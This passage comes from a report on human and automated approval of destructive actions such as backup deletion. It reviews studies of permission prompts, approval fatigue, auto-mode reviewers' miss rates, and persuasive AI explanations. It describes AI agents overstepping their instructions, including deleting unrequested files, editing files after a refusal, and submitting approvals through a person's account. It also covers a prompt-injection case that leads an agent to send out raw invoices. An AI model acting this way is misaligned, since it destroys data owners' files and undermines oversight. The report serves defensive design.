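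At high dependence, the second person catches only about half of the first person's errors, however skilled they are. Better training also helps little when a checker is already reliable. At moderate dependence, reducing N from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the chance of repeating a colleague's error only from 15.1% to 14.4%. Keeping N at 0.01 but giving the checker a separate source of information, so that dependence falls from moderate to low, lowers the chance to 6%. Training matters more when checkers are poor, since a checker with N = 0.3 repeats the error 40% of the time at moderate dependence. This supports the competence test in the original two-person rule.

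The formulas themselves are weakly supported. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, confirm the formulas but note that the handbook gives no documented basis for the values of 5%, 14.3% and 50%. The handbook recommended revising the values when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

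Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they got values from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level. But both actions failed in only one or two of the 12 to 16 trials behind each value, and the example includes only pairs with at least one such trial, which pushes the estimates up. The data also come from successive actions in a procedure, not from one person checking another's work. The formulas therefore help explain why dependence matters, but they aren't a sound basis for a company to calculate its own risk.

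The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it has since developed a model that starts from how the first failure changes the context of later actions. The model fits backup approval well, because a requester who has misunderstood a retention rule will usually write the misunderstanding into the request.

### When each person relies on the other

A checker may also make less effort because someone else is checking. Psychologists call this social loafing. It is closely related to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for an outcome they share with others.

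Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, studied 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to monitor an automated process, and they could verify each of its 144 decisions by opening the raw data. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while those who believed a partner was monitoring the same process checked 85.

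Between them, two partners covered 125 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each had checked as often as the people working alone, and they had chosen which decisions to check independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured checking effort rather than errors caught.

Cymek measured detection in two later experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants who shared the task and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person.

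A company could fairly easily give backup approvers feedback by sending them occasional test requests they should reject and telling each approver how many they let through. It could also assign each request to named people instead of notifying a large pool, so that nobody assumes a colleague has looked at it. Requesters may also need reminding not to rely on the approver, since an administrator who expects a colleague to catch mistakes may take less care over the request.

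### Two officials and a bribe

Governments and anti-corruption bodies recommend the four-eyes principle because a briber would have to corrupt two officials instead of one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber could offer money to an official, who could take it and grant a favor that gave the briber 16 units but cost the public 24. In some groups one official decided, and in others two decided together. Two officials who disagreed voted again, and could chat for a minute if they disagreed a second time. If they still didn't agree, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could veto it.

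With one official, 25% of the possible deals succeeded. If two such officials had decided independently, about 6% would have succeeded. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each stood to gain as much as a lone official, and 42% succeeded when they split the bribe and the costs.

The veto failed because officials chose not to use it. When the two officials at first disagreed about returning the favor, the deal still went through in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split bribes. In the chats, 56% of statements argued for what would earn the officials the most over time, and 12% mentioned the harm to others.

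If the first disagreement had ended each deal, only 24% and 22% would have succeeded, about the same as with one official. Participants might have voted differently under that rule, but the comparison suggests most of the damage came from the discussion. A company could therefore have approvers answer before they talk to each other and treat a refusal as final unless the requester supplies new facts.

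The experiment is most relevant to collusion, because both officials profited from the deal. Honest approvers gain little from a harmful deletion beyond closing a ticket and satisfying a colleague. Other results are also less discouraging. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put two people on the briber's side instead. They found no effect in a single round, but bribes were lower when the game was repeated.

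### How a deletion request differs from a dose

A nurse can compare the syringe with a prescription, but a backup approver often has no equivalent and has to judge whether anyone will need the data. A written retention schedule would give the approver something to check the request against, if it stated how long the company must keep each system's backups and someone other than the requester maintained it.

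Deletions are also much rarer than medication doses. The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to some 133 hours of nurses' time a day. At a company with five deletion requests a week, checks of the same length would take about half an hour a week. The company has time for independent checks that a busy ward can't fit in, and its approvers are less likely to fall into a routine, though they also get less practice. It loses the advantage of having few requests if it requires approval for every expired snapshot.

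Hospital studies measure everyday errors, but companies require a second approver for backup deletions mainly to prevent rare disasters. Even a sample of 5,140 doses is too small to show whether a second nurse occasionally prevents a death. So the lack of a measurable effect on ordinary errors doesn't prove that a second approver is useless against the deletion of a whole vault.

The nurses in these studies were also honest and were who they appeared to be, so the studies provide little evidence about how well a second person stops an intruder with a stolen password. They apply best to cases like Potthast's, in which an authorized person asks for the wrong thing by mistake.

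## Permission prompts for coding agents: how often people approve dangerous commands

By default, many coding agents show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a command before it runs. The user often has to judge a command they didn't choose and may not fully understand, whereas a nurse who double-checks a dose is looking for a mistake in familiar work. Permission prompts aren't multi-person authorization, because the approver is usually the person who gave the agent the task. But they show how people respond when a program requests approval for something harmful, and researchers have measured these responses much more closely than approvals in backup systems.

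The main worry is approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests after seeing too many of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a NIST consultation.

### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

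Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused, so the unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful requests that approvers let through) was 86.4%. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a language model decides whether to allow each of the agent's riskier actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but it can't be the whole explanation, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Sending people fewer requests therefore wouldn't by itself make them good approvers.

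Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode also lets the agent work for longer without interruption. The testers weren't guarding their own systems, and people may read more carefully when their own data is at risk. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's employees, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result.

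In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### What users do with real prompts

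Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans. People evidently read and push back when they are deciding what the agent should do. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch harmful plans.

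Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Administrators do something similar when they disable Veeam's four-eyes authorization before patching.

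For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. The user's part in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for the user to judge the command. A few involved both. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved harm that nobody could fully reverse. People are more likely to report damage than uneventful use, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage. They suggest that missing prompts, as in the Kiro and PocketOS incidents, are a more common problem than uninformative ones.

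Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding what it would do.

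In the same survey, however, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally.

### When people expect a threat

People did much better in a browser game by Alex Wauters, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters's scalex.dev article, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports that the average player missed about one threat in three, based on about 409,000 decisions over more than 40,000 plays.

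Players were best at spotting obvious destruction, such as a command to erase an entire disk, which they missed 11.7% of the time. They missed 35% of commands that reached beyond the task, for example to read stored passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which looks like a routine report but runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. 64.7% of players approved it, even though the game's log showed that the script sent data to an outside address. A request to "modify policy" in a backup system is similar, because its name doesn't reveal what the edit will delete.

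Players also blocked safe commands. They blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Wauters warns that about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than a developer sees at work, and that the players were under artificial time pressure. The players also knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and no warning. The two sets of commands differed too, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the warning. Still, the gap is another reason to send backup approvers occasional test requests, since approvers who expect them have more reason to look for threats.

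A third experiment tested people without a software background on everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 34 participants to approve or deny each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved 40.3% of these. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. With only 18 prompts, fatigue probably played little part, but participants also had no real files at risk.

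Yan let another 35 participants set rules in advance. For deletions, 29 of them chose "ask me" instead of "always allow" or "never". When the assistant then asked to delete the timesheet, 17 of the 29 approved. An "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, when the person may say yes. Multi-person authorization also leaves the decision about deleting backups for later, whereas a locked immutability setting blocks deletion until the retention period ends.

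### Two approvers with an 86.4% miss rate

If a company required two people like Anthropic's testers to approve a dangerous command, and they decided independently, both would pass it with probability

0.864 × 0.864 = 0.75

A second approver would lower the share of dangerous commands approved from 86% to 75%. It would take about 15 approvers, each with a veto, to match auto mode's 11%. If two approvers each approved dangerous commands as often as testers who had seen 50 or more prompts, about 90% of those commands would be approved.

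A quorum could let more dangerous commands through. If any three approvals out of five were enough and refusals didn't count, a dangerous command would pass 98% of the time. Two colleagues who rely on each other would catch even fewer dangerous commands than two independent approvers.

### Is a deletion request more like a prompt or a plan?

The 86.4% figure probably overstates how often backup approvers would let a harmful deletion through. At a company with five deletion requests a week, an approver would need ten weeks to see 50 of them. Each request names a colleague the approver can call. The approver also knows the company can't easily undo a deletion, and people say they take more care with such requests.

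The two approvers also have different interests. A developer who answers a permission prompt wants the agent to finish the job, and refusing means more work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever oversees an agent not benefit from approving its output. An Azure security administrator in another department meets this condition fairly well, but a Veeam administrator who needs to free space on a full disk for tonight's backup does not.

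In these ways, a deletion request is closer to a plan than to a prompt. But users can object to a plan because it describes what the agent intends to do. If a backup request shows only a role name or an operation, the approver has no more information than the players who saw `npm run analyze`.

Routine clean-up can also generate so many approval requests that they lose the advantage of being rare. In the NetApp example of 200 volumes that each lose one expired snapshot a day, approvers would reach 50 requests in about six hours. Nobody knows whether requests spread over a working day wear people down as fast as prompts in a coding session, but people who face 200 harmless requests a day will look for a shortcut, such as Veeam's option to approve requests in bulk. An AI agent that manages storage could produce a similar number of requests without any bad intent by asking to delete old backups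 one at a time.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. In the simulation, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending only some, and an attacker could get a harmful action approved by burying it among harmless ones. Turan assumed that the reviewer tires, so the simulation shows the effects of fatigue but not how quickly real people tire. The advice to send reviewers only some actions is still sound, and Microsoft gave similar advice in the NIST consultation, arguing that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. For backups, this supports letting scheduled expiry run without approval.

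### Approval rates from real systems

There don't seem to be any public figures for how often approvers refuse requests in backup systems, or in the wider class of systems that grant administrators temporary rights. Companies keep these records private, and the software may not make them easy to analyze. The help page *Past Access Requests report* from Okta, which sells sign-in and access software, says the report shows details only for approved requests. For a denied request, the report gives an ID that an administrator has to look up elsewhere. A company that wants to know its own refusal rate may therefore have to compile the figures itself.

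A refusal rate alone wouldn't show whether approvers review requests carefully. If they pass 99% of deletion requests, they may be rubber-stamping them, or nearly all the requests may be legitimate. To tell the difference, the company has to know how many of the requests were harmful, and planting test requests is the simplest way to find out.

*Who Approved This?* (2026) audited how a financial technology startup approved changes to its software. During the period when the startup enforced its approval rule, every change to the main version of the code had an approval on record, but an AI agent had submitted 71 of those approvals through a person's account. The records identified the account and the version it approved, but not who had made the decision.

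A backup product could have the same gap if an agent can use an approver's account. Similarly, Rubrik's log may not show which person was behind a service account's approval. The startup planned to give its agents their own identity, which would at least show which approvals came from a program.

### An automated reviewer as the second party

If software catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%, a company might reasonably let software approve deletions. An automated reviewer is always available, isn't subject to fatigue, and can respond within seconds. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

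How much such a reviewer catches depends heavily on the test. Two studies by outside researchers found much higher miss rates for auto mode than Anthropic did. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) used deliberately ambiguous instructions for managing servers and software. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) hid the harm inside tools the user had asked the agent to run.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful cases that got through |
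|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic's experiment) | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Harm hidden inside a tool (Wu and colleagues) | 63% |
| Ambiguous instructions (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

Anthropic examined misses among the 52 real actions and found that in most of them, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an administrator who tells an agent to free up space hasn't agreed to let it delete last year's backups, but an automated reviewer might treat the instruction as permission.

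Ji and colleagues found a different gap in auto mode, which allows edits to files inside the project without review. More than a third of the agents' changes were such edits. When the usual command for a clean-up task wasn't available, agents often edited files to get the same result, and on those tasks auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions. An agent in Veeam could similarly shorten a job's retention after the software refused a deletion. The researchers tested an early version of auto mode in April 2026, and say the result reflects harder tasks and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

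Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless twin that used exactly the same command, so a reviewer that read only the text couldn't tell the two apart. They ran auto mode with a different company's model as the reviewer, so the 63% may not match Anthropic's own setup. They also built a reviewer that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and checked what changed. With it, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. Backup software can count the recovery points a deletion would affect without running the deletion.

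Adding more automated reviewers can block more legitimate requests. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), two models in sequence approved 586 legitimate requests and made no wrong approvals. Adding a third model reduced the legitimate approvals to 502. A company could accept this more easily for backup deletions, which are rarely urgent, than for a developer's everyday commands.

If an automated reviewer replaces the second person, this is no longer multi-person authorization, and it wouldn't satisfy the NIST control that requires two qualified people. The reviewer can't phone the account's owner or factor in an audit due next month unless somebody has built that into the system. An attacker can also buy the same product, practice against it until a request gets through, and then use that request against every company that relies on the product. Anthropic itself still recommends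 human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

A safer arrangement is to let the software refuse a deletion but not approve one. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an inattentive human approver would add little protection. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so people and software tended to miss the same commands. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the software alone.

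A backup approver who sees a few requests a week should be able to do better, especially with information the software lacks. But they may take less care if they know a request has already passed an automated check, as people with a partner did in the chemical-plant experiment. The company should therefore have the approver decide before seeing the result of the check.

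## Experiments with AI-written reasons: does a plausible explanation win approval?

Suppose a company backs up 40 servers every night and keeps each backup for 365 days. On 1 December 2026 its backup storage is 94% full, and an administrator tells an AI agent to clear the alert. The agent asks to cut retention to 30 days and gives this reason: "Storage is 94% full, so tonight's backups may fail. Every restore in the past year used a backup less than two weeks old."

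Both sentences are true, and a busy approver would probably find them convincing. But they explain only why the company needs space and leave out what it would lose. The change would expire 335 of each server's 365 recovery points, or 13,400 in all. If the company discovered in January that an intruder had been in its network since October, it would have no backup from before the break-in. A company may need an old backup only once in several years, so a year without such a case doesn't rule one out.

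An approver who confirms that the storage is 94% full has checked the reason given for the deletion, but not the deletion itself. A second nurse's check is primed in the same way when she starts from the first nurse's answer.

### Why an honest mistake is hard to refuse

An agent that wanted to destroy the backups could have sent the same request. It wouldn't need to lie, because the true reason is good enough, so an approver who looks for signs of deception will find none, whether the agent is honest or not.

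AI models often make honest mistakes when they explain their work. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the written reasoning of four AI models as each worked on 100 programming tasks, and used another model to check the factual claims against the code and documentation. They estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were wrong. The error rate was 5.5% for claims about what the task required, 13.5% for claims about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7% for claims about what a proposed fix would achieve.

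Most of the errors were hard to spot. Of those the researchers confirmed by hand, only 11% referred to a wrong or nonexistent file, function or other object. The rest mostly named real things but misdescribed what they did. In one case, a model added a check for invalid settings and claimed that the program would run it automatically, but the program never did. An agent managing backups could wrongly write that a clean-up job removes only duplicate copies. The approver would find that the job exists, but would have to know how it works to see the mistake.

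Many wrong claims did no harm, since 97% of the successful attempts contained at least one. But the researchers traced 127 of the 188 failed attempts to wrong claims. The claims come from the models' working notes, so the error rate in finished requests may differ. Newer models don't seem to solve the problem. They completed more tasks than their predecessors but made more wrong claims, largely because they made more claims overall.

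An agent can also have its facts right but misjudge what it is allowed to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines actions that make sense for the task but that the user never authorized. In one example, four coding agents got the same harmless request to tidy up, and three deleted `.env.old`. The storage request goes wrong in a similar way, because an instruction to clear an alert isn't permission to delete eleven months of backups. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

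Asking the agent for its full reasoning may not help much. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite evidence that such reasoning doesn't faithfully represent how a model reached its answer. Giving the agent a missing fact may work better. When Wang and colleagues corrected a wrong claim that had led to a defect, the model fixed the defect in 89% of cases. An approver who replies that the company must keep its accounting backups for a year might therefore get a better proposal, at least from an honest agent, but the approver has to know about that requirement already.

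### Explanations make people follow the AI more often

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 people recruited online. Each participant made 20 judgments about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. For each judgment, they saw a table of facts about the person being judged and a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extreme version, the researchers told the model to write in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style".

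Reliance is the share of cases in which a participant gave the same answer as the AI. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised reliance, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants differed). These effect sizes were calculated from the study's test statistics. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if explanations had no effect.

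| What participants saw | Rise in reliance over the prediction alone | Participants who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 0.45 standard deviations (p = 0.03) | 31.2% |
| Mildly persuasive explanation | 0.37 standard deviations (p < 0.09) | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | Appeared to taper off | 23.8% |

With a rise of 0.45 standard deviations, a typical participant who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more than about two-thirds of those who saw only the prediction did. The result for mildly persuasive explanations was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

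With explanations, people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong. Participants were somewhat able to tell good predictions from bad ones when they saw only the prediction, but less able when they also saw an explanation. This comparison between right and wrong cases was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance.

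None of the explanations improved accuracy. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it, but they found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44). Fewer people beat the AI when they read a persuasive explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance too.

Unchanged accuracy is limited reassurance for backups, because wrongly approving a request can lose data the company needs, while wrongly refusing one usually causes only a delay. Suppose a team receives 100 requests, 95 sound and 5 harmful, and well-written reasons make its approvers 10 percentage points more likely to approve either kind. On average, they approve 9.5 more sound requests and 0.5 more harmful ones. Their accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, but the company loses data it needs one more time in every 200 requests.

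The study also suggests that approvers shouldn't rely on spotting pushy language. Neutral explanations had the clearest effect on reliance, although they mostly restated facts that participants could already see in the table. The agent's reason for cutting retention is similarly plain and factual. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to become more skeptical, but a backup approver may not learn of a mistake until somebody needs the missing copy.

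All these explanations were meant to support the model's actual prediction, not to mislead. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that with misleading explanations, people trusted wrong answers nearly as much as correct ones.

A field experiment found a similar result in a task closer to approving requests. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons. Both kinds of AI help improved decisions. Adding written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Evaluators seem to have treated a coherent story as a sign of a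 good recommendation.

The AI influenced these evaluators most when it recommended rejection. If the same were true of backup approvers, an agent could more easily talk them out of a deletion than into one. The experiment doesn't show whether it is, because evaluators routinely reject innovations, while approvers may feel awkward refusing a colleague's request.

### Whether expertise protects the approver

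Explanations can be useful to people who can check them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that physicians can use an explanation to verify the rationale behind a suggested diagnosis. A radiologist, for example, can compare the AI's description of a scan with the scan itself.

A 2026 study of skin-disease diagnosis tested how much this depends on training, with nearly 800 participants ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but also made them more likely to trust it when it was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Clinicians did best when they saw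 only the AI's prediction.

Expertise helped clinicians a lot in resisting incorrect AI assistance, though the two universities describe the result slightly differently. MIT IMES reports that the incorrect assistance didn't mislead them, while Columbia DBMI reports that its effect shrank sharply with training but didn't disappear.

Few people are expert in both how a backup clean-up rule works and how long the company needs its data. This is another reason to require approval from both a storage engineer and a records manager, since each can check the part of the agent's reason that the other would have to take on trust.

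### Four approval screens

Approvers could also get better information instead of better explanations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval screens in a study of 80 unpaid volunteers. They made 960 decisions about actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which were harmful.

In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

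A group of 20 volunteers used each screen. The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and described their combined effect in a sentence or two above the decision buttons. In the invoice case, volunteers read there that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.

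| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log and original instruction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence stated from trusted records | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

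Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the screen stated the consequence. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the second fall is estimated at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8, so stating the consequence may help a great deal or not at all. Volunteers who saw the consequence stated did decide faster than those who had to read the log.

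Volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with each step, from 110 out of 120 down to 103, so some of the gain in safety may have come from refusing more requests of every kind. That can't explain most of the gain, because they refused 37 more harmful requests with the last screen than with the first, but only 7 more legitimate ones. The additional 17 seconds per decision hardly matter, since deletion requests are rare.

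None of these experiments tested backup administrators. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers came from social media and had no systems of their own at risk. Half the requests they saw were harmful, whereas a backup approver may see only one harmful request every several years and develop approval fatigue after enough harmless ones. The exact percentages therefore probably won't carry over to backups, but the general finding is more likely to, because an approver can't refuse a deletion based on facts that aren't on the screen.

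### The retention request, rewritten

Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four principles. It repeats the user's original instruction word for word, shows the exact action that will run, states the combined consequence, and lets the approver inspect the evidence for each claim. A separate monitor records what the agent does, and never uses the agent's own account of it. Applied to the storage alert, the principles might produce this request:

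| Item | What the approver reads |
|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | "Clear the alert on the backup storage" |
| Exact change | Policy "Daily servers": retention from 365 days to 30 |
| Machines affected | 40, including accounting and payroll |
| Recovery points lost | 13,400 of 14,600 (92%) |
| Oldest date still restorable | 2 November 2026 (currently 2 December 2025) |
| Company's retention schedule | Accounting and payroll: 365 days |
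| Time left to undo the change | Until about 15 December 2026, through soft delete |
| Space freed tonight | Not known |
| Agent's reason | Storage is 94% full, and recent restores all used new backups |

The screen would state the consequence directly above the buttons: "After this change, nobody can restore any of these 40 servers to a date before 2 November 2026." This wording leaves out soft delete, which would allow the change to be reversed for the first two weeks, so a careful designer would put the deadline for undoing it beside the warning.

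The backup system would calculate the number of machines, the recovery points lost and the oldest restorable date from its own backup catalog. The agent would supply only the last row. It could still write a misleading reason, but it couldn't make 13,400 lost recovery points look like 130.

The rewritten request doesn't tell the approver to refuse. Hossain and colleagues' screen also left out any verdict, so that volunteers had to compare the consequence with the instruction themselves. The approver would see that accounting and payroll need 365 days of backups but would be left with 30. They could then refuse and suggest either shortening retention only for test servers or buying more storage.

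The unknown amount of space to be freed also matters. Backups often share data with later ones, so deleting 92% of the recovery points may free far less than 92% of the space. Soft delete presumably also keeps the expired backups on the disk for two more weeks. The company could therefore lose eleven months of history without clearing the alert in time for tonight's backups. The agent doesn't state in its reason how much space the change would free, although freeing space is the whole purpose of the request. If the system can't estimate the amount, showing "Not known" lets the approver see the problem and ask about it, which a blank or a guess would prevent.

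Existing products fall short of this. An Azure role request doesn't show how many recovery points are at risk, and Commvault's forecast report is available only after someone has changed the settings. Since the software can already work out which backups have expired, a preview before approval shouldn't be hard to build.

The request should still include the agent's reason because it may contain information the backup system can't provide, such as a customer's demand for erasure or the closure of an office. The approver should see the reason only after seeing the consequence and recording a first decision, and the software should log any change to that decision. If approvers often changed refusals to approvals after reading the reasons, the company could check whether those approvals were sound.

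The screen must also describe the change that will run. Hossain and colleagues recommend a new check if the details change after the review. This check would be easier in Veeam, which holds the exact deletion for approval, than in Azure, where the approver grants a temporary role.

### When the stated consequence is wrong or incomplete

The stated consequence can mislead approvers who trust it. If the backup catalog omits a server, the count of affected machines will be too low. An intruder who controls the backup server may be able to falsify the whole screen. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confidently worded but incorrect summary could cause the overreliance it is meant to prevent. They didn't test whether people notice such errors, but they recommend studying that next.

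In a test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. Among harmful actions that could only be understood from earlier steps, it flagged 86% when its records were complete and 64% when some were missing. A company that uses several backup products has the same problem with missing records, because no single catalog lists every copy.

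When the researchers let the monitor block actions by itself, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 in 120 runs to 6, and another's from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Backup software could likewise refuse any change that conflicts with the company's retention schedule, so that a persuasive reason couldn't get a prohibited change through. Approvers would then see only requests that the schedule doesn't settle or for which the system lacks information.

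Harm that builds up over several requests is harder for approvers to catch. Suppose that instead of asking to cut retention to 30 days at once, the agent sends five requests a week apart, each cutting it by 67 days. Each would delete 2,680 recovery points, and each could come with the same true reason about storage. An approver who had accepted the first would find it hard to explain why the second was different. This could happen without any scheming, because the agent may just be responding to a new alert each week.

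Stating the consequence didn't help Hossain and colleagues' volunteers reject requests whose harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the full log and 7 of 30 with the consequence stated. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a sentence about the latest step isn't enough. For retention, the backup system could also show the total effect of successive cuts. On the third request, the approver would read that retention had been 365 days two weeks earlier and would now fall to 164, and that the three cuts together would delete 8,040 recovery points.
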